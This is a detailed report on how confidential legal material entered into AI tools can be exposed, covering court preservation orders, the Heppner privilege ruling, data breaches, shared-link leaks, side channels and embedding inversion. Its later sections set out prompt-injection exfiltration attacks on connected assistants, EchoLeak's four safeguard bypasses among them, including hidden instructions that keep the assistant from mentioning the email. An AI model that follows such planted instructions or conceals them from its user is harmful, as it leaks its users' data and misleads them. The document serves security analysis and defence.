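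Moving the monitoring records to the customer changes who can read them, but the records still exist. The solicitor's firm would hold a log of everything its lawyers had asked, and an opponent in a lawsuit could try to get it.

### When a court overrides deletion

Providers that promise to delete user data almost always make an exception for legal duties. In 2025 that exception affected most of OpenAI's users. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. They argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence whenever it deleted a conversation.

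On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". When users deleted a conversation, it still disappeared from their view, but OpenAI moved a copy into separate storage. OpenAI also kept copies of temporary chats.

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team (now ChatGPT Business), as well as the API unless the customer had a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, so it applied to only some of the products that businesses buy. A firm on the Team plan would have counted as using a closed tool under the American Bar Association's test, but OpenAI still had to keep the firm's deleted chats, just as it kept those of a student with a free account.

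OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted conversations ended on September 26, 2025. It still had to keep the conversations it had already preserved, so a letter deleted that summer could remain stored after that date. OpenAI limited access to a small legal and security team, and the preservation order did not itself give the publishers access to any conversations.

In a later order, in November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to remove identifying details from a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations and give it to the publishers' side. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the lawsuit, since nearly all of them had nothing to do with news articles. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

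The sample left out business accounts and the API, so in this case the distinction between public and enterprise tools did predict whose chats were exposed. The publishers' lawyers and experts could read the sampled chats, although a court order restricted what they could do with the text. Any merger discussed in 2024 had probably become public or been abandoned by then, but a chat could still reveal a trade secret even with names removed.

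### The ruling in *Heppner*

Rakoff (2026) soon quoted Stein's order in *United States v. Heppner*, a case about confidentiality, to support the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to a public AI platform that keeps them in the normal course of business. That reasoning would also cover most business customers, because they disclose their text voluntarily and most providers keep it in the normal course of business.

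In November 2025, the FBI seized about 31 documents from Heppner's home that recorded his exchanges with Claude. Heppner already knew he was the target of the investigation when he created them. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged, so the judge had to decide whether prosecutors could read them. The prosecutors agreed not to inspect them until the court ruled.

The agents found the documents in Heppner's home, not at Anthropic, so the case shows a loss of legal protection rather than a leak from the provider. Deleting the conversations from Claude or having a zero-retention agreement would not have removed those copies.

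Rakoff found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" elements of attorney-client privilege:

1. They were not communications between a client and a lawyer, because Claude is not a lawyer. He wrote that this alone disposed of the claim.
2. They were not confidential, because Heppner had shared the contents with Anthropic under a privacy policy that allowed the company to collect and disclose them.
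3. Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. Rakoff thought this a closer question, because Heppner intended to discuss the results with his lawyers. But they had not told him to use Claude, and Claude itself disclaims giving legal advice.

He also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation. In his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative, and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them. Rakoff disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision in which a magistrate judge in the same district had read the doctrine more broadly. Another judge might therefore protect similar documents as work product, even if the user had a free account.

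### What the privacy policy allowed

Rakoff relied on the version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect on February 19 of that year. He wrote that Anthropic uses inputs and outputs to "train" Claude, but the policy allowed this only if Anthropic's systems had flagged the conversation for safety review, or the user had reported it or opted in.

Anthropic did adopt training by default for consumers later in 2025. Heppner used Claude that year, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The opinion gives no exact dates, so Rakoff's description may fit the terms that applied to some of the conversations, but it doesn't fit the document he cited.

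Rakoff's point about disclosure is stronger. Anthropic reserved the right to give personal data to third parties in connection with "claims, disputes or litigation", and to government regulators as the law required. He concluded that users had notice that Anthropic might disclose their data even without a subpoena. A person who wants to keep a defense strategy from prosecutors could reasonably worry about that, whether or not the company trains on their inputs.

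### Would better terms have changed the result?

The February 2025 policy did not cover accounts that an employer provides under a business contract, where Anthropic processes data on the employer's behalf. The table compares two hypothetical versions of Heppner's case. In the first, he uses such an account under a contract that bans training, limits storage and restricts disclosure. In the second, he keeps his consumer account, but his lawyers tell him to use Claude.

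| Reason for refusing protection | Better terms alone | A lawyer's direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude is not a lawyer | Same result | Possibly different |
| The exchanges were not confidential | Probably different | Same result |
| He was not seeking legal advice | Same result | Possibly different |
| The documents were not work product | Same result | Probably different |

Better terms alone would not have made the documents privileged, since Rakoff treated the first reason as sufficient to reject the claim. He suggested that if a lawyer had directed the use of Claude, it could "arguably" have worked like an accountant or other skilled professional who helps a lawyer and whose exchanges with the client can be privileged. But the problem with confidentiality would have remained, so a claim of privilege would probably have needed both better terms and a lawyer's direction. The law firm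 McGuireWoods similarly recommends using an enterprise tool with strict terms and documenting the lawyer's direction, but warns that the opinion does not settle whether even this combination is enough.

The solicitor with the merger letter is in a different position from Heppner. If the letter contains legal advice to her client, it was privileged before she opened any AI tool. That privilege doesn't depend on Claude being a lawyer. She only needs to avoid losing it, and the provider's terms matter much more for that.

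Rakoff dealt with this situation only in a footnote, which he included because Heppner had also typed in things his lawyers had told him. Even if that information was privileged, Rakoff wrote, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". He then added the privacy policy as a further reason. The footnote can be read as treating the first reason as enough on its own, in which case an enterprise contract would not help. It can also be read as depending on the policy, in which case a contract that requires the provider to keep the text confidential could preserve the privilege.

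## Exposure through breaches, shared links and side channels

Confidential inputs can leak in ways that don't involve training. A contract can oblige a provider to keep the merger letter confidential, but strangers may still see it because of a software fault, a break-in or a badly designed sharing button. Someone watching an encrypted connection may also work out what a conversation is about without reading any of it.

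### One user's chats in another user's history

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history if both users were active at about the same time. OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user data from a cache.

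The servers kept a set of open connections to this store and reused them for successive requests. On each connection, a server put requests into one queue and took the next reply from another. If the server canceled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue and the next request could receive it. This mismatch usually caused an error, but if the leftover reply contained the type of data requested, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person.

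At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in canceled requests. Over the next nine hours, this may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. OpenAI believes very few people's details reached someone else.

A title alone could reveal the merger, because chatbots usually name a conversation after its subject. The incident counts against public tools, but OpenAI did not launch a business version of ChatGPT until that August. The fault did not depend on the type of customer, so an enterprise product using the same software in the same way would have had it too.

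### Databases left open

In January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone could open over the internet without a password. According to Fortune (2025), Wiz found it "within minutes" of starting to look. BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records* reports that the database held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6 and including users' chat histories and secret keys. Wiz published its findings on January 29, so the logs covered about three weeks, though the database may have been open for less time.

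A similar mistake in 2026 exposed much more. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that 302.ai, an aggregator that offers many companies' models through one service, left 17.6 million files in open storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) reports that the files also included business documents. Researchers at the news site Cybernews, who found the files, did not confirm that anyone had accessed them maliciously.

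An aggregator's customer might choose a model because its maker has strict privacy terms, but those terms do not protect a copy that the aggregator keeps.

### Thefts from the companies that run the models

The most serious cases of 2026 involved inference providers, companies that run AI models on their servers for other businesses. Most people whose text passes through these companies have never heard of them. A legal technology firm might send a solicitor's letter to a provider directly or through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers.

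*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested such services by planting bait in about two million prompts. Each prompt contained unique web links and working login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). If anyone used a key, the researchers knew that someone had read that prompt. Dragos calls these keys canaries, a term also used for the planted text in memorization tests, but the keys reveal theft rather than memorization by a model.

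Between July and November, the researchers caught attackers stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, in late October, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods and began trying the stolen keys within hours. Dragos is almost certain that they also copied real customers' requests, which the same companies were processing alongside the bait requests.

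This method catches only thieves who try the cloud login keys left as bait. A trader who broke in to read about takeovers might ignore them, so three is a minimum.

Zero data retention did not prevent the thefts. In two of the breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a flag asking for it, according to anoni.net's Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). Moore said, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Even a provider that stores nothing has to read the text to answer, and an intruder can copy it at that point.

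Some of the leaks didn't require a break-in. On some reselling marketplaces, the seller who offers the lowest price handles the request and can open the log and keep the customer's prompt. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each serving one provider's version of a model. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, and the research did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. The announcement also links to a notice from Together, another hosting company, about leaked prompts from June and July 2026.

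MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, said its security software had been copying web links from some requests and automatically opening some of them, even when the requests carried a zero-retention flag. It has switched this off on the affected routes and deleted the recorded links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Opening those links could still be serious for a law firm, because a solicitor's prompt might include a private link to a folder of deal documents.

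A request sent through an aggregator reaches more companies than one sent under Setup E, in which a program uses OpenAI's API under a zero-retention agreement. Each company that handles a request can see the full text. A law firm that buys a finished product may not know which arrangement its supplier uses.

### Trackers and shared links

Some chatbots' web pages send text from conversations to outside companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas et al., 2026) examined the web interfaces of 42 AI chat platforms, including some for legal and health questions. Of these, 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, outside companies whose scripts measure visitors or support advertising, and nine sent users' exact prompts. The scripts run in the user's browser, where the text is readable, so an encrypted connection to the provider does not stop them from collecting it. Many platforms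 also sent users' email addresses, which could let a tracker connect a title about a takeover with a particular solicitor.

A user can also publish a conversation by accident. A "share" button usually creates a web page with a copy of the conversation and a long, random address. Anyone who has the address can open the page without logging in, so the conversation stays private only while the address is secret. If the address appears on the open web, a search engine can find the page and may include it in its results, unless the page carries an instruction to leave it out. Shared pages on the same service have addresses that begin the same way, so anyone can search for that common part and get a list of the indexed ones.

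In 2025, ChatGPT let users make a shared chat discoverable by search engines. Users had to pick a chat to share and then tick a box, according to OpenAI's statement in Search Engine Land. Fast Company found more than 4,500 such chats on Google, according to Search Engine Journal, although CPO Magazine gives the same investigation's count as over 100,000. Some contained confidential work material. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* mentions evaluations of job applicants and proprietary code.

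On July 31, 2025, OpenAI removed the option to make chats searchable. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) treats the episode as evidence that privacy settings are hard to design, since a significant number of people had made their chats searchable without meaning to.

Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, got even less warning. Nolan (2025) reports in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations, which contained business details and at least one password. Sharing a chat automatically published its link on Grok's website, with no notice that the page would be public. A solicitor who used the share button only to email a summary to herself could have made it searchable on Google.

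An enterprise tool can prevent leaks through shared links by requiring recipients to sign in to the organization's workspace. Choosing a business product can therefore reduce this risk, provided the product has that restriction and an administrator has not turned it off.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

The operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi network cannot decrypt the solicitor's conversation, but can see the size of each encrypted message and when it passes. This is a side channel, an observable by-product of computing that reveals something about the data. It can give away the topic of a conversation in the following way:

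1. Many services send each token of the answer as soon as the model produces it, so that the user can start reading.
2. Encryption hides the text but barely changes its length: size(encrypted) = size(original) + C, where C is a small constant. A long word therefore makes a larger message than a short one.
3. The observer records a series of sizes and time gaps, (s₁, t₁), (s₂, t₂) and so on. Answers about the same topic tend to produce similar series because they share vocabulary and structure.
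4. The observer has already asked the same service many questions about the topic, and many about other things, and used the recorded traffic to train a program to tell them apart.
5. The program compares the solicitor's traffic with those patterns and estimates whether she is discussing the topic.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this attack for Microsoft on 28 models. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They then tested the program on versions of the question that were not in its training data.

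They measured precision, the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering, and recall, the share of money-laundering conversations that the program flagged. Their main score averages precision over all levels of recall. It exceeded 98% for 12 of the 28 models, though they give the number as 17 in their text. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% on OpenAI's servers and 93.4% on Microsoft's, so the host affected the score even for the same model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, scored 84.0%.

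Real surveillance is harder because few people discuss any given topic. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000f),

where r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the program wrongly flags. McDonald and Bar Or project a precision of 100% for 17 models at a recall of 20%. But this only means that f was zero in their test. Their figures imply that the test used about 2,340 unrelated questions. One wrong flag among them would have reduced the projected precision to about 4.5%, meaning that roughly 19 of every 20 flagged conversations would be innocent. They also advise caution about the projection.

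An observer who already suspects one person has a much easier task. If half of a takeover lawyer's conversations concern live deals, even a fairly inaccurate program could indicate which evenings she is working on one. It would not reveal the target company's name unless the observer had also trained it to recognize that.

After McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed message to disguise its size. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, partly because the timing remained visible. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or think the added text probably removes the practical risk from current methods. Some other providers declined to make changes or did not reply.

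Whether a tool is labelled public or enterprise does not predict this risk. The experiments used the APIs that businesses build on, and a zero-retention agreement does not change the traffic an observer can record. How the host sends its answers matters more. Sending the whole answer at once would remove most of the pattern in the traffic, although an observer could still see the answer's total length and the delay.

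### Faster answers from a shared cache

A second side channel requires only an account with the same provider. Some providers cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice, so the model can start answering sooner when a new input begins with text already in the cache. If customers share a cache, an unusually fast answer can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

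Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account, and measured how long the second answer took to begin. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts.

Researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure did so for an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as document search. With the chat models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, sharing occurred only within an organization.

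The trader would have to know the letter's text from its first word onward, and enough of it to make the time saving noticeable. The method worked well with prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but its accuracy fell to chance as prompts got shorter. He could confirm that someone had sent a letter he already had, but that would be of little use to him.

Gu and colleagues could not extract an unknown prompt one token at a time, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token and because testing a guess adds it to the cache. Standard templates may be more vulnerable. If the trader had the firm's template and was missing only the target's name near the top, guessing the right name would extend the cache match through the standard text that followed, while a wrong guess would end it at the name.

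At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding cache between customers. Fahey (2026) notes in *CacheProbe* that most providers now separate caches by account or organization, and investigates whether OpenRouter undoes this separation. If an aggregator sends all its customers' requests through its own account, the provider may treat them as one organization.

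Even a cache limited to one organization slightly weakens a law firm's internal information barriers. A lawyer who is barred from the merger could, in principle, use response times to check whether a colleague had sent a particular document. Gu and colleagues suggest separate organizations for groups that must not share information.

### Whether public tools leak more often

The table compares the main exposures and thefts. It leaves out the two side channels, which researchers demonstrated in tests, and faults in connected assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Including those faults would add cases to the enterprise side.

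| Incident | Type of product | Cause | Known scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT histories | Public | Software fault | Payment details of up to 1.2% of active Plus subscribers; no figure for chat titles | Nine hours for payment details, March 2023 |
| DeepSeek database | Public | No password | Over a million log entries | Logs from January 6, 2025; disclosed January 29 |
| ChatGPT shared links | Public | Optional search setting | Over 4,500 chats, or over 100,000 | Option removed July 31, 2025 |
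| Grok shared links | Public | Links published automatically | Over 370,000 chats | Reported August 2025 |
| 302.ai files | Aggregator | Open storage | 17.6 million files | Reported October 2026 |
| Three hosting companies | Business | Break-ins | All test requests in some periods; real customers' losses unknown | From mid-July 2026; largest theft in late October |

Public tools account for most of the incidents, but the table's only confirmed theft by intruders was from business services. The number of incidents is a poor measure of the risk to each user. Suppose a public service has 50 million users, a business service has 500,000, and a fault exposes one user in 10,000 on each. The fault would expose 5,000 people on the public service and 50 on the business service, though every user faced the same risk.

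Outsiders can also find some failures more easily than others. Anyone could search Google for shared chats, and Wiz needed only minutes to find DeepSeek's database, but detecting the thefts from hosting companies took months and about two million prompts. Large business customers may have security staff who notice a breach sooner than consumers would, but these companies have little reason to publicize it.

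European data protection law requires providers of public and business tools to disclose breaches to different parties. A provider that controls consumers' personal data must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, and must tell users if the risk to them is high. A provider that processes data for a business customer must tell that customer, which then decides whether it must report the breach. The theft of an offer price may trigger neither duty, because a price is not personal data.

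Private notification leaves gaps in the public record. OpenRouter told affected customers about the 2026 incidents, but acknowledged that "not all affected providers have posted publicly." AI incident databases often depend on press coverage, so they may miss such cases. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), for instance, relies on news articles to classify the exposure as an incident.

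The record therefore can't show whether public tools are more likely to leak a given letter. It is a better reason to ask how many companies handle the letter than to ask whether the tool is public. A paid legal product might send the letter through its developer, an aggregator and a hosting company, any of which could be breached, while a free ChatGPT account might expose it to fewer companies.

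## Leaks from assistants connected to an organization's files

A connected assistant can leak the merger letter even if only one company processes it and nobody breaks into that company's servers. In setup D, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the firm's mail and files through connectors, which are links that let an AI assistant search or act on an organization's systems. Much of its input therefore comes from its own searches. It may retrieve the letter for a colleague who should not see it, or it may read a stranger's email that contains instructions to send the letter outside the firm.

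### How an assistant finds the right passage

A model that has not been trained on a firm's documents can answer questions about them only if their text is in its input. Assistants usually put it there by retrieval, which works as follows:

1. Software splits each document into short passages.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
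3. The software stores the embeddings in an index, which also records the document each passage came from.
4. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts that into numbers too, and the software looks for the passages with the most similar embeddings.
5. The software adds the text of those passages to the question, and the language model reads everything together and answers.

The usual measure of similarity between a question q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

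cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If the question were (3, 4) and a passage from the merger letter were (4, 3), their similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. A passage about the office canteen at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to the question, so the software would fetch the letter. Real embeddings are much longer, and one of OpenAI's current models produces 1,536 numbers for each passage.

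This search compares meanings, so a question about "companies our clients might buy" can bring up the letter even if none of those words appear in it.

### Files that too many people can open

Suppose a partner needs to share a merger folder with three colleagues and, in a hurry, gives everyone in the firm access. This may do no harm for years, because nobody else knows the folder exists. Then a lawyer on the other side of the information barrier asks Copilot what the firm knows about the target, and Copilot summarizes a letter from the folder.

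This problem is called oversharing. Unlike training, retrieval can respect a document's access rights, but it applies them as the firm set them, including any mistakes. In a firm with 500,000 documents, an error in one per thousand would leave 500 open to the wrong people.

Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS* gives a health worker's account of opening Copilot for the first time. Copilot showed shared documents, HR folders, files with sensitive patient information, and the kind of letters hospitals send when a patient's care has gone wrong. The worker panicked, wondered whether they had just exposed NHS data to the internet, and closed it. Seeing a file in Copilot does not publish it, so the worker confused exposure to the internet with exposure within the organization. They still had good reason to be surprised at how much one ordinary account could reach.

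Redmond's *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* describes the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch as "staggering". Administrators now have more controls. For example, Restricted Content Discovery hides chosen sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service, from Copilot. A firm could use it to hide the sites for every live deal, but the merger team would then lose Copilot's help in finding its own documents.

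### The confidentiality labels that Copilot ignored

Firms can also attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to a file or email. Bertram (2026) explains in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that the label's name does not stop Copilot from using the file, though many people assume it does. An administrator must either restrict what the label lets people do with the file or write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that makes Copilot skip files with that label. Even then, Copilot can reveal a file's title or cite the file, and a user can get around the rule by uploading text directly. A title such as "Offer for" followed by a company's name would by itself reveal the merger.

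In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails labeled confidential even though customers had set up rules to prevent it. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) points out that sent mail is an obvious place to test such a rule.

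Customers first reported the fault on January 21, but it may have begun earlier. Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3 and was rolling out a fix by February 10. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft believed it had solved the problem four weeks after the first report, though it was still monitoring the last affected systems.

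A Microsoft spokesperson said the Copilot bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The exposed messages were ones the user had written. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that they presumably included the earlier messages quoted in each thread, so some incoming mail was probably affected too.

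If Microsoft's account is right, no letter reached the wrong person through this fault alone. But the solicitor's email to her client would have been in Sent Items, where the firm would have wrongly believed that Copilot could not read it. The fault matters more if an outsider can influence what Copilot does with the text it reads.

Labels also work only if somebody applies them. Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabeled files out of answers from Cowork, another part of Copilot, if Microsoft's software has classified the files as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release date.

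### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. It works because retrieval combines everything into one input:

x = provider's instructions + user's question + passage 1 + passage 2 + …

The model predicts its answer from its entire input, with no reliable way to separate the text it should obey from the text it should only summarize. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data in separate, strictly defined fields. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that this fix doesn't work for language models, because both the instructions and the documents are in ordinary language.

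An attacker can use prompt injection to steal documents if three conditions hold:

1. The assistant has access to private data.
2. It reads content that an outsider can write.
3. It has some way to send data out.

The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but the first two are part of what makes an email assistant useful, since it has to read the user's private mail and much of that mail comes from outsiders. The third is easy to overlook because displaying a picture can be enough. When a browser loads a picture from the internet, it sends the picture's address to the server that holds it, so if the assistant has written a secret into that address, the server's owner receives the secret.

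### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that all three conditions held in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product the Upper Tribunal would later recommend in *Munir*. Their attack, EchoLeak, began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When he or she later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant, the attack got past four safeguards:

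1. A filter looked for instructions aimed at an AI system. The researchers had phrased theirs as a request to the human recipient, so the filter missed them.
2. Another filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognize a less common way of writing them.
3. Copilot normally needed the user to click a link before any data left. The researchers had it produce a picture instead, which the user's software loaded automatically.
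4. The page refused to load pictures from unapproved websites. The researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service, which was on the approved list and fetched the address for them.

The most sensitive text in Copilot's input would then appear in the attacker's server logs. The hidden instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

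Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a predecessor to EchoLeak that was reported to Microsoft in February 2024. An email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters, though the user still had to click the link for the data to leak. Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, also had a flaw that leaked data through links.

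### Findings since EchoLeak

Researchers have since found several more ways to get data out of connected assistants.

| Finding | Product | What the user had to do | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question | None known |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | ChatGPT connected to Gmail | Run a research task | Demonstration only |
| Reprompt, early 2026 | Consumer version of Copilot | Click a link | Demonstration only |
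| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link | Demonstration only |
| ChatMate, August 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask about a malicious document | Demonstration only |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question | None known |
| Rovo | Atlassian's workplace assistant | Nothing beyond normal use | Demonstration only |

SearchLeak's instructions were in a link to a genuine Microsoft website, so the attack did not need an email in the inbox. Copilot treated the search text in the link's address as a command. Microsoft had a safeguard that made pictures in an answer harmless, but it acted only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already loaded the picture. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, reports that the company's test sent out the title of an email. It also lists acquisition plans among the files within reach. The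 Next Web notes that link filters were unlikely to catch the attack because the address belonged to Microsoft.

The same company had already used this trick against the consumer version of Copilot, as Taler (2026) describes in *Reprompt*. The researchers were surprised that it also worked on the enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger protection.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious document gave the attacker a live channel into the user's Copilot session. The attacker could read each answer before choosing the next question, and so could start with a vague question about current deals and work toward the offer price for one of them.

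*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a report from the security company Cato Networks, describes three more attacks on Copilot. Each starts with an email that the recipient does not have to open. The attacks sent data out through a picture, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed them between September 17 and November 15, 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), one documented safeguard failed to block outgoing traffic from the closed environment where Copilot works.

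Other companies' products have had the same weakness. Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian, could leak project records and internal documents even when the customer had restricted web searches, as PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows.

None of these cases has a known victim, but victims would have trouble noticing. In ShadowLeak, an email with invisible instructions made ChatGPT's research tool send data from the user's inbox to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the employer's security logs. Microsoft and OpenAI can search their own records for such attacks, but a law firm mostly has to rely on what they report.

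### How well the defenses work

A filter that detects most injected instructions may still give weak protection, because an attacker can keep trying, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they extracted books from chatbots. If a filter stops 99% of malicious emails, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with different wording has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

An attacker can also buy a Copilot subscription and test attacks on it before sending one to the firm. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of known attacks therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who adapts.

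Microsoft's record supports this concern. After EchoLeak, it began removing certain links and images from incoming content before Copilot read it. Over the next 18 months, skilled outside researchers found at least five working attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot: SearchLeak, ChatMate and the three in ReLeak. Microsoft fixed most of what they found before it was made public, but ordinary customers were already using the safeguards that failed.

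Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text so that the model does not follow instructions in it, and limiting which websites the assistant's answers can contact. A strict limit is more dependable in principle, because it works even if marking fails and the model follows malicious instructions. But EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got around such a limit through a Microsoft service on the approved list, Teams in one case and Bing in the other. The limit is ineffective if an approved service will fetch any address it receives.

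Administrators can also remove one of the three conditions. Since August 2026, they have been able to test a setting that stops Copilot from using external or untrusted emails. The setting is off by default, according to *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026). *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports long delays before the setting took effect in tests, so a firm that switches it on after a warning may remain exposed for days.

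This setting makes Copilot much less useful to a law firm. Clients, opponents and other firms' lawyers are all outside the organization, so Copilot would ignore much of the correspondence that the solicitor most wants it to read. It could summarize her own emails about the merger, but not the client's replies.

### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

The index that makes retrieval possible is also a new target for theft. Researchers at Cornell University showed in 2023 that text can be recovered from its embeddings, the lists of numbers used to represent it. Some organizations keep their documents in-house but store the embeddings with an outside database company, mistakenly assuming that nobody can read them.

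Recovering text from its embedding is called embedding inversion. Write φ for the embedding model and e for the stolen embedding. The attacker looks for the text x̂ whose own embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e).

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a program to make a first guess. They computed the embedding of the guess, compared it with the stolen one, and had a second program correct the text to reduce the difference. They repeated this up to 50 times.

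The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about 24 words) exactly. Longer passages were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, the success rate fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81. But a thief may not need the exact text. In a test on short extracts from hospital notes with invented patient names, the method recovered only 26% of the extracts word for word, but 89% of the patients' full names.

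Later methods need less preparation or less access:

| Research | What the attacker needs besides the embeddings | Test text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Use of the same embedding model, and a program trained for it | Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens | 92% recovered exactly |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Use of the same embedding model | First 32 tokens of Enron emails | Some information from over 80% |
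| Jha and colleagues, 2025 | Any other embedding model | 50 Enron emails | Some information from up to 80% |
| Elaasar and Lopes, 2026 | Use of the same embedding model, and a program trained for it | Instructions of 60 to 80 characters | 24.5% to 47.4% recovered exactly, for OpenAI's model |

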